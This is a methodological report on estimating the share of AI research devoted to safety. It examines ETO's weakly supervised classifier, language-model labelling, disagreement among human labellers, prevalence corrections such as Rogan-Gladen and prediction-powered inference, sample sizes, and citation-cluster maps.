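These scores also imply that safety articles made up about 31% of the test, compared with about 3% of AI articles in ETO's corpus. For every 100 safety articles, the classifier found about 80 and wrongly included about 29 non-safety articles. Its F1 score of 88.7% for non-safety articles is possible only if there were about 224 of them. The classifier labelled about 85% of the test articles correctly. Its precision on the whole corpus may be quite different, because non-safety articles are much more common there.

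### How the rules limit the classifier

Ratner and colleagues present the final model's ability to go beyond the rules as one of the method's strengths. Suppose one rule labels articles that mention "reward hacking", but no rule covers "specification gaming", another name for nearly the same thing. Articles that use either term will contain words such as "agent", "reward" and "unintended". The final model can learn those words from the labelled articles and use them to find articles that mention only "specification gaming".

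This works much less well for a line of research with its own vocabulary. An agent foundations paper might discuss logical uncertainty and decision theory without using any of the words in ETO's rules. If other rules label papers like this "not safety", the final model learns to treat their vocabulary as evidence against safety. The hand-made labels don't correct this, because ETO used them to develop and test the rules and trained the final model on the rules' output. Most of the rules look for words or dates, so the model is likely to share many of the weaknesses of a keyword search.

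ETO chose rules that had a precision of at least 74% on the development set. This is a sensible way to exclude bad rules, but it doesn't ensure that the rules cover every agenda. Rules for robustness papers and for papers on supervising advanced models can both meet this threshold, even if the first finds most of its target papers and the second finds few.

ETO's rules for telling safety research from unrelated work use publication year as one signal, which could affect its growth figures. If a rule votes "not safety" on older articles whatever their topic, the weak labels will make safety research look rarer in earlier years, and some of the growth that ETO reports will come from the rule. ETO's documentation doesn't specify how many rules use dates or which way they vote.

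The classifier is also getting old. ETO had built it by June 2023, and ETO's log of major changes to its corpus lists no revision since, but the latest window runs to 2024. Papers on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, became more common after ETO wrote its rules. The classifier can recognise these papers only from vocabulary they share with older safety research.

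### Language models that read abstracts

In the newest method, an analyst gives a large language model a prompt containing a definition of safety research and a paper's title and abstract. The model returns a label, sometimes with a reason. The definition replaces the thousands of labelled examples used to train a classifier, though the analyst still needs a much smaller set of labelled papers to test the prompt.

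A language model can use context that a keyword search ignores. Silva chose one because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be statistical as well as social. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the conference count behind the 8.3% figure, also used one. Both counts used models from the DeepSeek family, so agreement between them would be weaker confirmation than agreement between counts that used unrelated models.

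CSET has used this method for other topics. Aiken and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to summarise each paper's motivation, problem and methods in one sentence. They then prompted it to decide from that summary whether the paper was about developing large language models, about designing and making chips, or neither. Precision was 88% and recall 100% for language models, and 86% and 73% for chips. The model can't take account of anything that the summary leaves out. ETO still uses the older, weakly supervised classifier for safety.

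Before that, *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 could identify AI papers, treating arXiv's subject tags as the right answers. Its nine prompts combined three roles for the model (reader, researcher or subject-matter expert) with three wordings. The ranges in the table span the results for the three roles.

| Wording of the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
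|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 76–79% | 91% |
| Plus an instruction to choose "AI" only when confident | 91% | 92–94% |
| Plus clearer instructions on how to answer | 92% | 92–94% |

Adding one sentence of instruction improved GPT-3.5-Turbo by 12 to 15 percentage points, while changing the role made little difference. Testing only the basic instruction would have made the model look much worse at the task than it was. The models tested are now far out of date, and finding AI papers is easier than finding safety papers because AI is a larger field and has official tags.

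Accuracy also varied by subject. With the best prompt, GPT-4 labelled 99% of machine-learning papers correctly but only 84% of robotics papers. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled only 67% of multi-agent systems papers correctly. If accuracy varies in a similar way across safety papers, a language model will undercount some agendas more than others, just as a keyword search does.

Toney-Wails and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 scored well partly from memory, because its training data may have included arXiv papers and their tags. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken raise the same concern about testing language models on public datasets, so they use password-protected ones. An analyst who tests a prompt on well-known safety papers may get a score that overstates how well the model will sort papers published after its training.

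Toney-Wails and colleagues also used GPT's labels to train a new classifier, and compared it with one trained on arXiv's tags. On papers from 13 leading AI conferences, the classifier trained on GPT's labels scored 82% and the other scored 73%. But if every paper from an AI conference counts as an AI paper, a classifier that labelled everything as AI would score 100% on this test. Measured against GPT's own labels, the new classifier had a recall of 92% and a precision of only 70%, so it may have scored higher on the conference papers just because it labels more papers as AI.

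Newer studies in other fields suggest that the reliability of a language model's labels depends on the question. *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini sorted section headings from a sample of 1,000 papers into ten types in three separate runs. Agreement between the runs was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This shows that a model can be consistent with itself, though it could still make the same mistake in every run.

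Different models may agree much less. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers. The two always agreed on whether a paper stated the purpose of its disease model, but agreed only 67.1% of the time on the authors' main disciplines and 49.4% on their sub-disciplines. For sub-disciplines, GPT-4.1 matched human coders on 32.4% of papers and GPT-5.0 on 37.4%. Sorting safety papers into agendas is probably more like choosing a sub-discipline than checking whether a paper states its purpose.

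*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes producing a set of labels again with other models and prompts, and concludes that the method doesn't depend on the exact model. But it may be easier to tell whether a paper follows open-science practices, such as sharing data, than whether it belongs to a research field.

Silva's study has the most relevant figures because it sorted safety papers. A second model from a different family, Gemma 4, labelled a sample using the same prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The models had a kappa of 0.89 on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but only 0.46 on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count. They gave the same answer to the second question for 85% of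 papers, but kappa is much lower because most papers passed, so two models could often agree by chance. One of the researchers reviewed 34 disagreements on that question and sided with the study's main model in 29. This review misses any paper that both models got wrong.

An analyst can test how much a count depends on the model and prompt by repeating it with others. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) does part of this by comparing three prompting strategies. A safety count given as a range across several reasonable prompts would be more informative than a single figure.

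### The limits of human labels

Precision and recall are measured against human labels, so they are only as reliable as those labels. To test how stable its definition was, ETO had other CSET researchers independently relabel 256 of the 2,806 articles. Their labels matched those of ETO's staff 75% of the time. With a sample of this size, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 80%.

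A simple model shows what 75% agreement implies. Suppose each person gives the right label with probability *a*, and different people make mistakes independently. Two people agree when they are both right or both wrong:

> agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If agreement is 0.75, *a* is about 0.854, so nearly 15% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with those labels and appear to be only about 85% accurate.

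ETO's classifier also matches about 85% of the human labels, but about 15% of those labels are wrong, so the published scores are consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 70% or as high as about 99%. If almost all the labels it disagrees with are wrong, it corrects the labellers' mistakes and its accuracy is about 99%. If those labels are all correct, it repeats every human mistake and adds its own, and its accuracy is about 70%.

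The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. ETO wrote the rules and the labels from the same definition, so the two are likely to share mistakes. The classifier also agrees with ETO's staff more often than the other CSET researchers did, which suggests it has learned some of the staff's labeling habits. But the 256 articles may have been unusually hard to classify, which would also explain the gap.

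Human labels are much more reliable when the question is clear. In *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026), pairs of researchers agreed on whether an abstract was about biology 96% of the time. By the same formula, each researcher would be correct about 98% of the time.

More labellers would help with careless mistakes. For *When AI Meets Science*, three people independently labelled each of 911 abstracts. If three people with ETO's implied accuracy labelled each safety article, the majority label would be right about 94% of the time. But that estimate assumes that a right answer exists and that people sometimes miss it by accident. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a paper explaining a medical prediction tool is safety research because they disagree about what safety research is. A third reader can only show which view is more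 common. ETO says there is no objectively correct answer to whether an article is AI safety research.

ETO's staff and the other CSET researchers disagreed on 64 of the 256 articles in the sample. Their counts of safety articles could be the same, if the disagreements were split evenly, or differ by as many as 64, if they all went the same way. ETO reports only the overall rate of agreement, which doesn't show how far apart the two counts were.

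## How sorting errors distort an estimated share

Safety papers are rare, so a classifier has far more chances to include a paper wrongly than to miss one. If safety papers make up 3% of a corpus, there are about 32 other papers for each one. A classifier that wrongly accepts 1 in 32 of those other papers will add about as many false safety papers as there are real ones. Analysts who know a classifier's error rates can use a short formula to calculate the size of this effect and correct the count.

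### From the true share to the observed share

Let *p* be the true share of safety papers, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The observed share *q* is the fraction of papers that the classifier labels as safety. It has two parts, the real safety papers that the classifier finds and the other papers that it wrongly includes:

> *q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 AI papers, of which 300 are safety papers, and the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It finds 240 of the 300 safety papers and wrongly includes about 49 of the other 9,700. The observed share is 2.9%, close to the true 3%, because the 49 papers wrongly included nearly make up for the 60 missed. However, about one in six of the papers labelled as safety papers is not one.

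The errors cancel out like this only near one share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that the raw figure is too high below a threshold and too low above it. With the error rates in the example, the threshold is 2.4%. If the true share rose from 1% to 8%, the observed share would rise from 1.3% to 6.9%, so eightfold growth would look like fivefold growth.

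Solving the formula for *p* gives the correction:

> *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented it for disease, where the fraction of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the fraction who are ill. In the example, the correction gives (2.885% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) = 3%, which is the true share.

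The denominator, *r* − *f*, measures how much better than chance the classifier is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that dividing by a small denominator magnifies every other error. For safety papers, the numerator causes more trouble because the false positive rate may be about as large as the observed share, so a small mistake in *f* can remove most of the estimate or add a lot to it. The table shows the corrected estimates for an observed share of 3%, roughly the current figure in ETO's data, at different false positive rates, assuming 79.8% recall.

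| False positive rate | Corrected share | Labelled papers that really are safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

### Why ETO's test scores can't correct its share

ETO publishes its classifier's precision and recall but not its false positive rate, which can be calculated from the published scores. The figures below are calculated from those scores and are not reported by ETO.

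For every 100 safety articles in the test set, the classifier missed 20.2 and wrongly labelled 29.4 other articles as safety articles. If it correctly rejected *T* other articles, the F1 for those articles is 2*T* / (2*T* + 29.4 + 20.2). The macro-averaged F1 implies a value of 88.7%, so *T* ≈ 194.5. The test set therefore had 194.5 + 29.4 ≈ 224 other articles for every 100 safety articles, and the false positive rate was 29.4 / 224, or about 13%.

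This assumes that all the scores come from the same hand-labelled articles and that the macro average weights both groups equally. The published scores are rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, which only allows the false positive rate to vary between 12.9% and 13.3%. Chance adds more uncertainty because the test set was small. If it contained 15% of the 2,806 hand-labelled articles, about 290 of them weren't safety research, and the true rate could be from about 9% to 17%.

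A false positive rate of 13% can't hold for ETO's whole corpus. At that rate, about 230,000 of the roughly 1.8 million AI articles in its latest edition would be wrongly labelled as safety, but ETO counts fewer than 58,000 safety articles in total. The correction turns the current share of about 3% into −15%, and the 2% that ETO reported in its previous edition into −17%. Even a rate of 9% gives a negative share.

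Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, treats a result below zero as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Some analysts replace negative results with zero instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In a test, the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, and the study set its corrected share to zero wherever the observed share was below that rate. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Doing the same with ETO's figures would give the absurd result that nobody works on AI safety, and would hide the sign of a problem with the inputs.

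The problem is that ETO's hand-labelled test articles came from a set it had chosen as potentially relevant to safety. The higher proportion of safety articles does no harm by itself, since Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the test set has a different mix from the papers it is applied to. But as Fiedler points out, this holds only if the classifier's mistakes depend only on the true label, which is very unlikely here. A paper from a safety workshop that turns out to be about ordinary accuracy is hard for the classifier to reject, while a paper on spotting crop disease in photographs is easy. The test set had many hard cases, but most of the corpus probably consists of easy ones.

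The false positive rate across the whole corpus can be at most about 3%, which is what it would be if every article that ETO labels as safety were mislabeled. That limit is less than a quarter of the rate in the test, but it doesn't rule out any row of the table.

Precision depends on how common safety papers are, so multiplying the count by precision and dividing by recall isn't a valid correction. For ETO, that calculation would turn 3% into 2.7%. In a corpus where 3% of papers were about safety, the error rates from the test would lower precision from 73% to 16%. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, precision in that corpus would be about 83%. We can't tell from ETO's scores which precision is closer to the truth, so we don't know whether its estimate of safety's share is too high or too low.

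### Unequal error rates between agendas

If two agendas have 200 papers each, and a classifier finds 90% of the first agenda's papers and 45% of the second's with no false positives, it counts 180 and 90. Its overall recall is 67.5%, and dividing both counts by that gives about 267 and 133. The total is now correct, at 400, but the second agenda still appears half the size of the first. Using the same recall to correct every agenda multiplies all the counts by the same number, so it never changes their ranking.

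Correcting every count with the same recall can also make a wrong ranking look more trustworthy. If an agenda with 45% recall had 200 papers and one with 90% recall had 150, the counts would be 90 and 135. An analyst who applied the same recall to both would report corrected figures that still put the smaller agenda well ahead.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged their answers. Mistral Large was much better at telling right from wrong answers for Qwen 2.5 (*r* − *f* = 0.38) than for Gemma 3 (*r* − *f* = 0.09). Correcting both scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be worse than no correction if the error rates differed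 enough. Fiedler recommends measuring *r* − *f* separately for each group and checking whether the groups differ before sharing any correction between them. The same check is needed when counting safety papers by agenda.

False positives distort the counts of small agendas most. In a corpus of 50,000 papers, a false positive rate of 0.05% adds about 25 papers to an agenda's count. That hardly changes the total for an agenda with 600 real papers, but an agenda with 20 would appear to have up to 45 and so could seem to have attracted more interest than it has. Low recall can also make a neglected agenda look even smaller.

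A study of arXiv papers used separate false positive rates for reviews and other papers. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would stop accepting unpublished review and position papers, saying that language models were writing many of them. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested this claim on papers' titles and abstracts. One of its methods estimates the machine-written share of a group of papers from the words in them. To find the method's false positive rates, Elazar and Antoniak ran it on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. They counted anything it detected as a mistake, which gave rates of 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers.

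After correction, they estimated that language models had written 21.4% of reviews and 14.0% of other papers from 2023 to 2025. Reversing their formula gives uncorrected figures of about 32% and 16%. Without the correction, reviews would have seemed twice as likely as other papers to be machine-written, rather than about one and a half times as likely. Applying the lower rate of 1.9% to both groups would have left the estimate for reviews at about 30%.

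Elazar and Antoniak assumed that the method missed no machine-written papers and that its false positive rate hadn't changed since 2022. If it missed 20% in each group, the corrected shares would be about 28% and 18%. As a check, they ran a commercial detector that had flagged none of the older papers, and it also found a higher share among reviews, at 20.0% against 11.4%. Someone counting safety papers can't measure false positives on older papers this way, because researchers were already writing about AI safety in every year that ETO covers.

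Error rates can also vary with the length of the text. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, used software to label each sentence in which a paper cites an AI model. If the software wrongly labels 1% of sentences, a paper with one such sentence has a 1% chance of at least one false label, and a paper with 30 has a 26% chance. The study used hand-labelled samples to estimate this problem and chose upper limits for its false positive rates, so that its counts would be too low if anything. That is cautious when arguing that something is widespread, but an undercount favours the argument that an agenda is neglected, so the cautious choice there is to risk overcounting.

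### Growth that isn't there

A classifier's recall can change from year to year. When it falls because researchers adopt new terms, the classifier can miss growth, just as an outdated keyword list does. If an agenda's output doubles while recall halves, the count stays the same. Rising recall makes the count grow even if output doesn't. If an agenda produces 100 papers every year but its researchers start using phrases the classifier recognises, recall might rise from 40% to 80%, and the count would double.

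As AI safety becomes fashionable, researchers may start describing work they were already doing as safety research. A jump in the count after 2022 could therefore be partly new research and partly a change in how abstracts describe the same kind of work. Running the same classifier on every year's papers doesn't solve this, because the wording of the papers can change even when the research doesn't.

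Growth in AI research can also raise the measured count of safety papers. Suppose there are 1,000 safety papers in each of two years while the number of AI papers rises from 100,000 to 200,000. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier labels about 1,295 papers as safety papers in the first year and 1,795 in the second. The measured count grows by 39% although the true number is unchanged. The estimated share falls from 1.3% to 0.9%, while the true share halves from 1% to 0.5%.

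### Checking a random sample by hand

The most direct correction is to have people label a random sample of papers from the corpus. The safety share of the sample then estimates the true share, with a margin of error that depends only on the size of the sample and the accuracy of the labelers. But this method does not use the classifier's labels, which cover every paper in the corpus.

Prediction-powered inference uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals from a small set of human labels and a large set of machine labels, with no assumptions about how the machine works. For an average, *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision policies, writes the estimate as the sum of two terms:

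> estimated share = share the classifier labels as safety in the whole corpus + average of (human label − classifier label) in the hand-checked sample

Each label is 1 for safety and 0 for anything else. Suppose the classifier from the first example labels 2.9% of a corpus as safety, and people read 2,000 papers chosen at random from it. They find 60 safety papers. The classifier labelled 48 of those as safety, along with 10 others that were not, for a total of 58. The second term is (60 − 58) / 2,000, or +0.1 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.9% + 0.1% = 3.0%.

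This correction works only if the hand-checked papers are a random sample of the corpus. In ETO's test set, people labelled about 31% of the articles as safety and the classifier labelled about 34%, a difference of −2.8 percentage points. Adding that difference to an observed share of 3% gives 0.2%. This result is as wrong as −15%, but more likely to mislead because it looks possible.

If the classifier is poor, its labels add more noise than information, which can make the interval wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the machine labels. The weight is close to 1 when the classifier is good and falls towards 0 when it is bad, at which point the method relies on the human labels.

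The table compares margins of error for the same random sample of 2,000 papers when the true share is 3% and recall is 80%. The margins are approximate 95% intervals in percentage points, calculated from the standard formulas, including Lee and colleagues' formula for the Rogan-Gladen correction.

| Method | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.75 | ±0.75 |
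| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.54 | ±1.03 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.46 | ±0.81 |
| The weighted version in *PPI++* | ±0.44 | ±0.61 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful than prediction-powered inference when an analyst can't draw a random sample but has good reason to think the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates everywhere. Lee and colleagues use it because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labelled papers have a different mix from the rest.

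### How many papers to read

Suppose safety's true share is 3% and an analyst wants to rule out 2%. A random sample of 1,000 AI papers would contain about 30 safety papers, but chance could make it 20 or 40, and 20 is the number expected if the share were 2%. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 60, give or take 15, while a share of 2% would give about 40. For an 80% chance of ruling out 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, the analyst needs about 1,750 papers. At two minutes per abstract, that is about 60 hours of reading.

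ETO's staff read 2,806 articles. A random sample of that size would have been enough to tell 2% from 3%, but it would have contained only about 84 safety articles, too few to develop and test 83 rules. Choosing likely safety papers instead was reasonable for building a classifier, but it left ETO unable to check its estimated share.

To show that the share rose from 2% in one year to 3% in another, the analyst would need to read more papers because both figures are uncertain, about 3,800 from each year.

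Sampling the papers in two groups takes less reading than a simple random sample for the same precision. The analyst draws some papers at random from those the classifier labelled as safety and some from those it rejected, then weights each group's result by the group's size in the corpus. With the error rates from the first example, reading 300 labelled papers and 1,200 rejected ones gives a margin of about ±0.45 points. A simple random sample would need about 5,600 papers to match that. Most of the reading has to be in the rejected group, where about 1 paper in 160 is a safety paper that the classifier missed. The 1,200 rejected papers would contain only seven or eight of these, so the margin is rough.

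Random samples of AI papers are little use for checking how well a classifier finds papers from a single agenda. If an agenda makes up 0.1% of AI research, a sample of 2,000 papers will contain about two of its papers. The analyst needs a separate sample for each agenda, drawn from a list of its papers made without the classifier, such as the publication pages of groups known to work on it. Searching for the agenda's best-known phrases would make the classifier look more accurate than it is, since it is most likely to identify the papers that use them.

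These samples can be small. With 50 papers from each of the two agendas above, the analyst would measure recalls of about 90% and 45%, with margins of error of about 8 and 14 percentage points. Dividing each count by its recall gives 200 papers for each agenda, with a range of about 183 to 220 for the agenda that the classifier recognises well and about 153 to 288 for the other. These ranges are too wide to show which agenda is larger, but narrow enough to reject the twofold gap in the raw counts. The analyst could also split each set of 50 papers between older and newer work to see whether recall has fallen, although 25 papers from each period would reveal only a large drop.

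All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. However, two groups of CSET researchers disagreed on a quarter of the articles that both labelled. Disagreement should be rarer in a random sample, where most papers are obviously not about safety, but even a few wrong labels can distort the estimate. If readers find every safety paper and wrongly accept 1% of the others, a true share of 3% will look like about 4%.

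## Maps built from citations and co-authorship

Keyword searches and classifiers sort papers one at a time by their text. Analysts can instead group papers by the links between them, assuming that people who work on the same problem tend to cite each other. A map made this way doesn't depend on any particular word, so it can reveal safety research that goes by another name. It works much less well for small or new agendas.

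### From citations to groups

On a citation map, each paper is a point, and citations provide the links between points. An algorithm looks for groups of papers with many links to each other and few to anything else. The analyst, or another program, then labels each group with phrases that are common in its titles and abstracts. Citations can link two papers in three ways:

- Direct citation links them if one cites the other.
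- Co-citation links them if a later paper cites both. Each later paper that does so strengthens the link.
- Bibliographic coupling links them if both cite the same earlier paper. Each shared reference strengthens the link.

Suppose two teams publish papers on sandbagging in the same week, with five references in common. Bibliographic coupling links the papers immediately because they share references. Direct citation doesn't link them, because neither team had seen the other's paper, and co-citation doesn't link them until a third paper cites both.

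According to *science mapping*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), links like these measure association and don't show how papers are related in meaning. ETO notes that researchers may be more likely to cite people in their professional network. So an agenda whose researchers all know each other will probably form a clearer group than one of the same size whose researchers work alone.

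The algorithm needs a score for how good a grouping is. ETO uses modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected if every paper kept its number of links but the links joined papers at random:

> modularity = sum over all groups of [links inside the group / all links − (link ends in the group / all link ends)²]

Suppose papers A, B and C all link to each other, D, E and F do the same, and C also links to D. That makes 7 links and 14 link ends. Each trio has 3 links inside it and 7 link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.18 to the score, and grouping the papers into the two trios scores 0.36. Putting all six papers in one group scores 0, and moving C in with D, E and F scores 0.12. The algorithm would choose the two trios, as most people would.

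### The Map of Science

ETO's Map of Science divides the Merged Academic Corpus into nearly 92,000 research clusters. Until December 2025, ETO formed them from direct citations alone. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that some of the old clusters combined articles on wildly different themes just because one happened to cite another. The new method also uses the wording of titles and abstracts. ETO describes these steps:

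1. **Linking.** ETO links articles that cite each other, and also articles whose titles and abstracts a language model rates as similar.
2. **Screening.** It sets aside young and poorly connected articles. An article stays if it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others, or if it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one article and has at least one citation.
3. **Grouping.** It searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, using a method called the Leiden algorithm. The algorithm involves chance, so ETO runs it five times, drops the links that make the results vary, and runs it again.
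4. **Tidying.** It dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves their articles to the clusters they are most strongly connected to. It then does the same with the articles it set aside.
5. **Naming.** A Gemini model writes a title and summary for each cluster from its main fields, its key phrases and the titles of ten core articles.

After ETO drops the unstable links, fewer than 1% of articles switch clusters from one run to the next. This shows that the clusters are repeatable, but not that they match real lines of research.

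ETO treats a cluster as AI safety research if its classifier labels at least 10% of the cluster's articles from the past five years as safety. Users can change this threshold. An agenda with 200 papers spread evenly over ten clusters of 1,000 articles each would make up only 2% of each cluster, and might not show up at all.

The classifier's false positives could also lead ETO to tag a cluster that contains no safety research. This would happen if the classifier wrongly accepted 13% of the articles in a cluster on a neighbouring topic, the same rate as in ETO's test.

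Counting every article in a set of clusters can therefore badly inflate the total. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a study by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who looked for clusters on trustworthy AI in which at least 25% of articles matched their keywords. They found 18 clusters with 29,858 articles from the previous five years. That total includes every article in the clusters, and as few as 7,500 of them may have matched a keyword. As a very rough comparison, ETO points out that its own count of safety articles was also about 30,000.

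The five themes in the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) 2024 findings, such as data poisoning and algorithmic fairness, came from the old, citation-only map. ETO says the new clusters don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so nobody can follow those five themes forward on the current map. The search also favoured topics that were already big, because it looked for prominent, fast-growing clusters. Such searches can be strict. ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* required at least 2,000 new articles in five years and faster growth than 90% of clusters, so an agenda with 500 papers would fail however fast it was growing. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 clusters passed.

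### Safety clusters in 2022

ETO had no safety classifier when Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET searched an earlier version of the map for safety research. Their 2022 study covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a model learns what people want instead of working towards a fixed objective.

They took keywords from three overviews of the field and listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. This gave them 42 clusters, including one on spelling correction, probably because "error correction" was a keyword. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each and dropped the clusters where fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

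| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and hidden triggers in models | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
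| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Learning goals from human behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

Two clusters have two estimates because the study's main text and appendix disagree. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between 81% and 56%. Multiplying each cluster's size by its relevance gives about 5,600 papers on robustness, 4,200 on interpretability and between 2,500 and 2,900 on reward learning.

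Research on robustness grew fastest. There was almost none before 2014, and it began to grow rapidly around 2017. Interpretability grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. The European Union came a close second to the United States in this area, which Toner and Acharya thought might reflect European privacy law and its possible right to an explanation. Reward learning grew more steadily, mostly within robotics. Much of it seemed to have aims other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

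After finding the clusters, Toner and Acharya looked for the most-cited papers in each area to identify what they called foundational papers. The choice therefore depended on which clusters the keywords had found. For robustness, the foundational papers were two from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples.

They also found a cluster on AI risks and the future of AI, which dealt with AI safety more directly than any other. It had 1,268 papers and had grown steadily since 2010. Its most-cited works included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a technical research agenda. They judged 41% of its papers relevant, enough to meet their threshold, but fewer than half of the cluster's papers were AI papers, so they left it off their main list and out of their count of AI safety research.

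This search could find relevant papers that keywords alone would miss. Suppose 80% of a 1,000-paper cluster is relevant, but only 5% uses any of the keywords. A keyword search would find at most 50 of the 800 relevant papers. Toner and Acharya could reach all 800 because the papers cite each other, whatever words they use.

A cluster still had to pass the 5% test to be listed. They left the phrase "distributional shift" out of their keywords because people use it in many areas of machine learning. None of their eight clusters was mainly about out-of-distribution detection, which was one of ETO's prominent themes two years later. The topic may have been too small in 2021, or the keywords may have missed it.

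They suggested that safety might be less than 1% of AI research, since clusters made up mostly of AI papers had over 1.9 million papers in total. But the eight clusters cover only three areas and leave out safety papers in other clusters, so this figure is probably too low. ETO's first classifier-based estimate was 2% for 2017 to 2022.

### Where small and new agendas end up

Modularity can merge separate small groups when the map is large, a flaw that matters most for small agendas. Suppose the two trios in the earlier example are part of a larger map, with no links to the other papers. Once the map has 25 links, merging the trios gives a higher score than keeping them apart, although the trios themselves haven't changed. This happens because the number of links expected by chance between two small groups shrinks as the map grows, until even one link between them is more than expected.

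Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that modularity can miss small groups even when they are unmistakable. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) puts the threshold for a group's internal links at the square root of half the links in the network, which is 1,000 for a map with two million links. An agenda of 150 papers that each cite five of the others has only 750 internal links, so modularity could merge it into a neighbouring group. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) adds that a few false links, such as wrongly matched references, are enough to merge two small, unrelated groups.

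Analysts can compensate with a resolution setting, which multiplies the chance term. With a setting of 0.2, the two trios merge even when they are the only papers on the map, while a setting of 3 breaks each trio up. The number of agendas on a map therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of setting. The Constant Potts Model, a different score, avoids the resolution limit, as *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) explains, but analysts still have to choose how densely linked a group must be. ETO's documentation names modularity as its score and gives no resolution setting.

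Redrawing a map also moves some papers to different topics. Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, sorts papers into topics by their citations. In its *Citation Topics*, the share of documents that stayed in the same top-level topic after a 2023 update ranged from 89.4% in arts and humanities to 97.9% in clinical and life sciences. Narrower topics, which are closer to the size of a safety agenda, may well change more. Toner and Acharya's clusters no longer existed by the time their study came out, because CSET had redrawn its map in August 2021. They listed the closest match for each cluster.

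New agendas can be missing from the map altogether. ETO last redrew its clusters in the second half of 2025, using only articles more than 1,000 days old, so nothing published after about March 2023 helped to define a cluster. The paper that introduced AI control as an agenda appeared in December 2023, so AI control can't have its own cluster, however many papers have since been written about it. ETO adds new papers to existing clusters, mainly according to what they cite, so papers on AI control will appear as growth in clusters on other subjects. A funder looking for a control cluster would find none and might conclude that the agenda was neglected.

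ETO's map misses some of the citations in work that builds on forum posts. ETO records a citation only if both documents are in its corpus, and none of its sources is a forum. Suppose an agent foundations paper cites twelve forum posts, five papers on decision theory and three on machine learning. The map can use only the last eight references, which would pull the paper towards a decision theory cluster where hardly anything else is about AI safety. The comparison of titles and abstracts might correct this, but only if the corpus contains enough similar papers.

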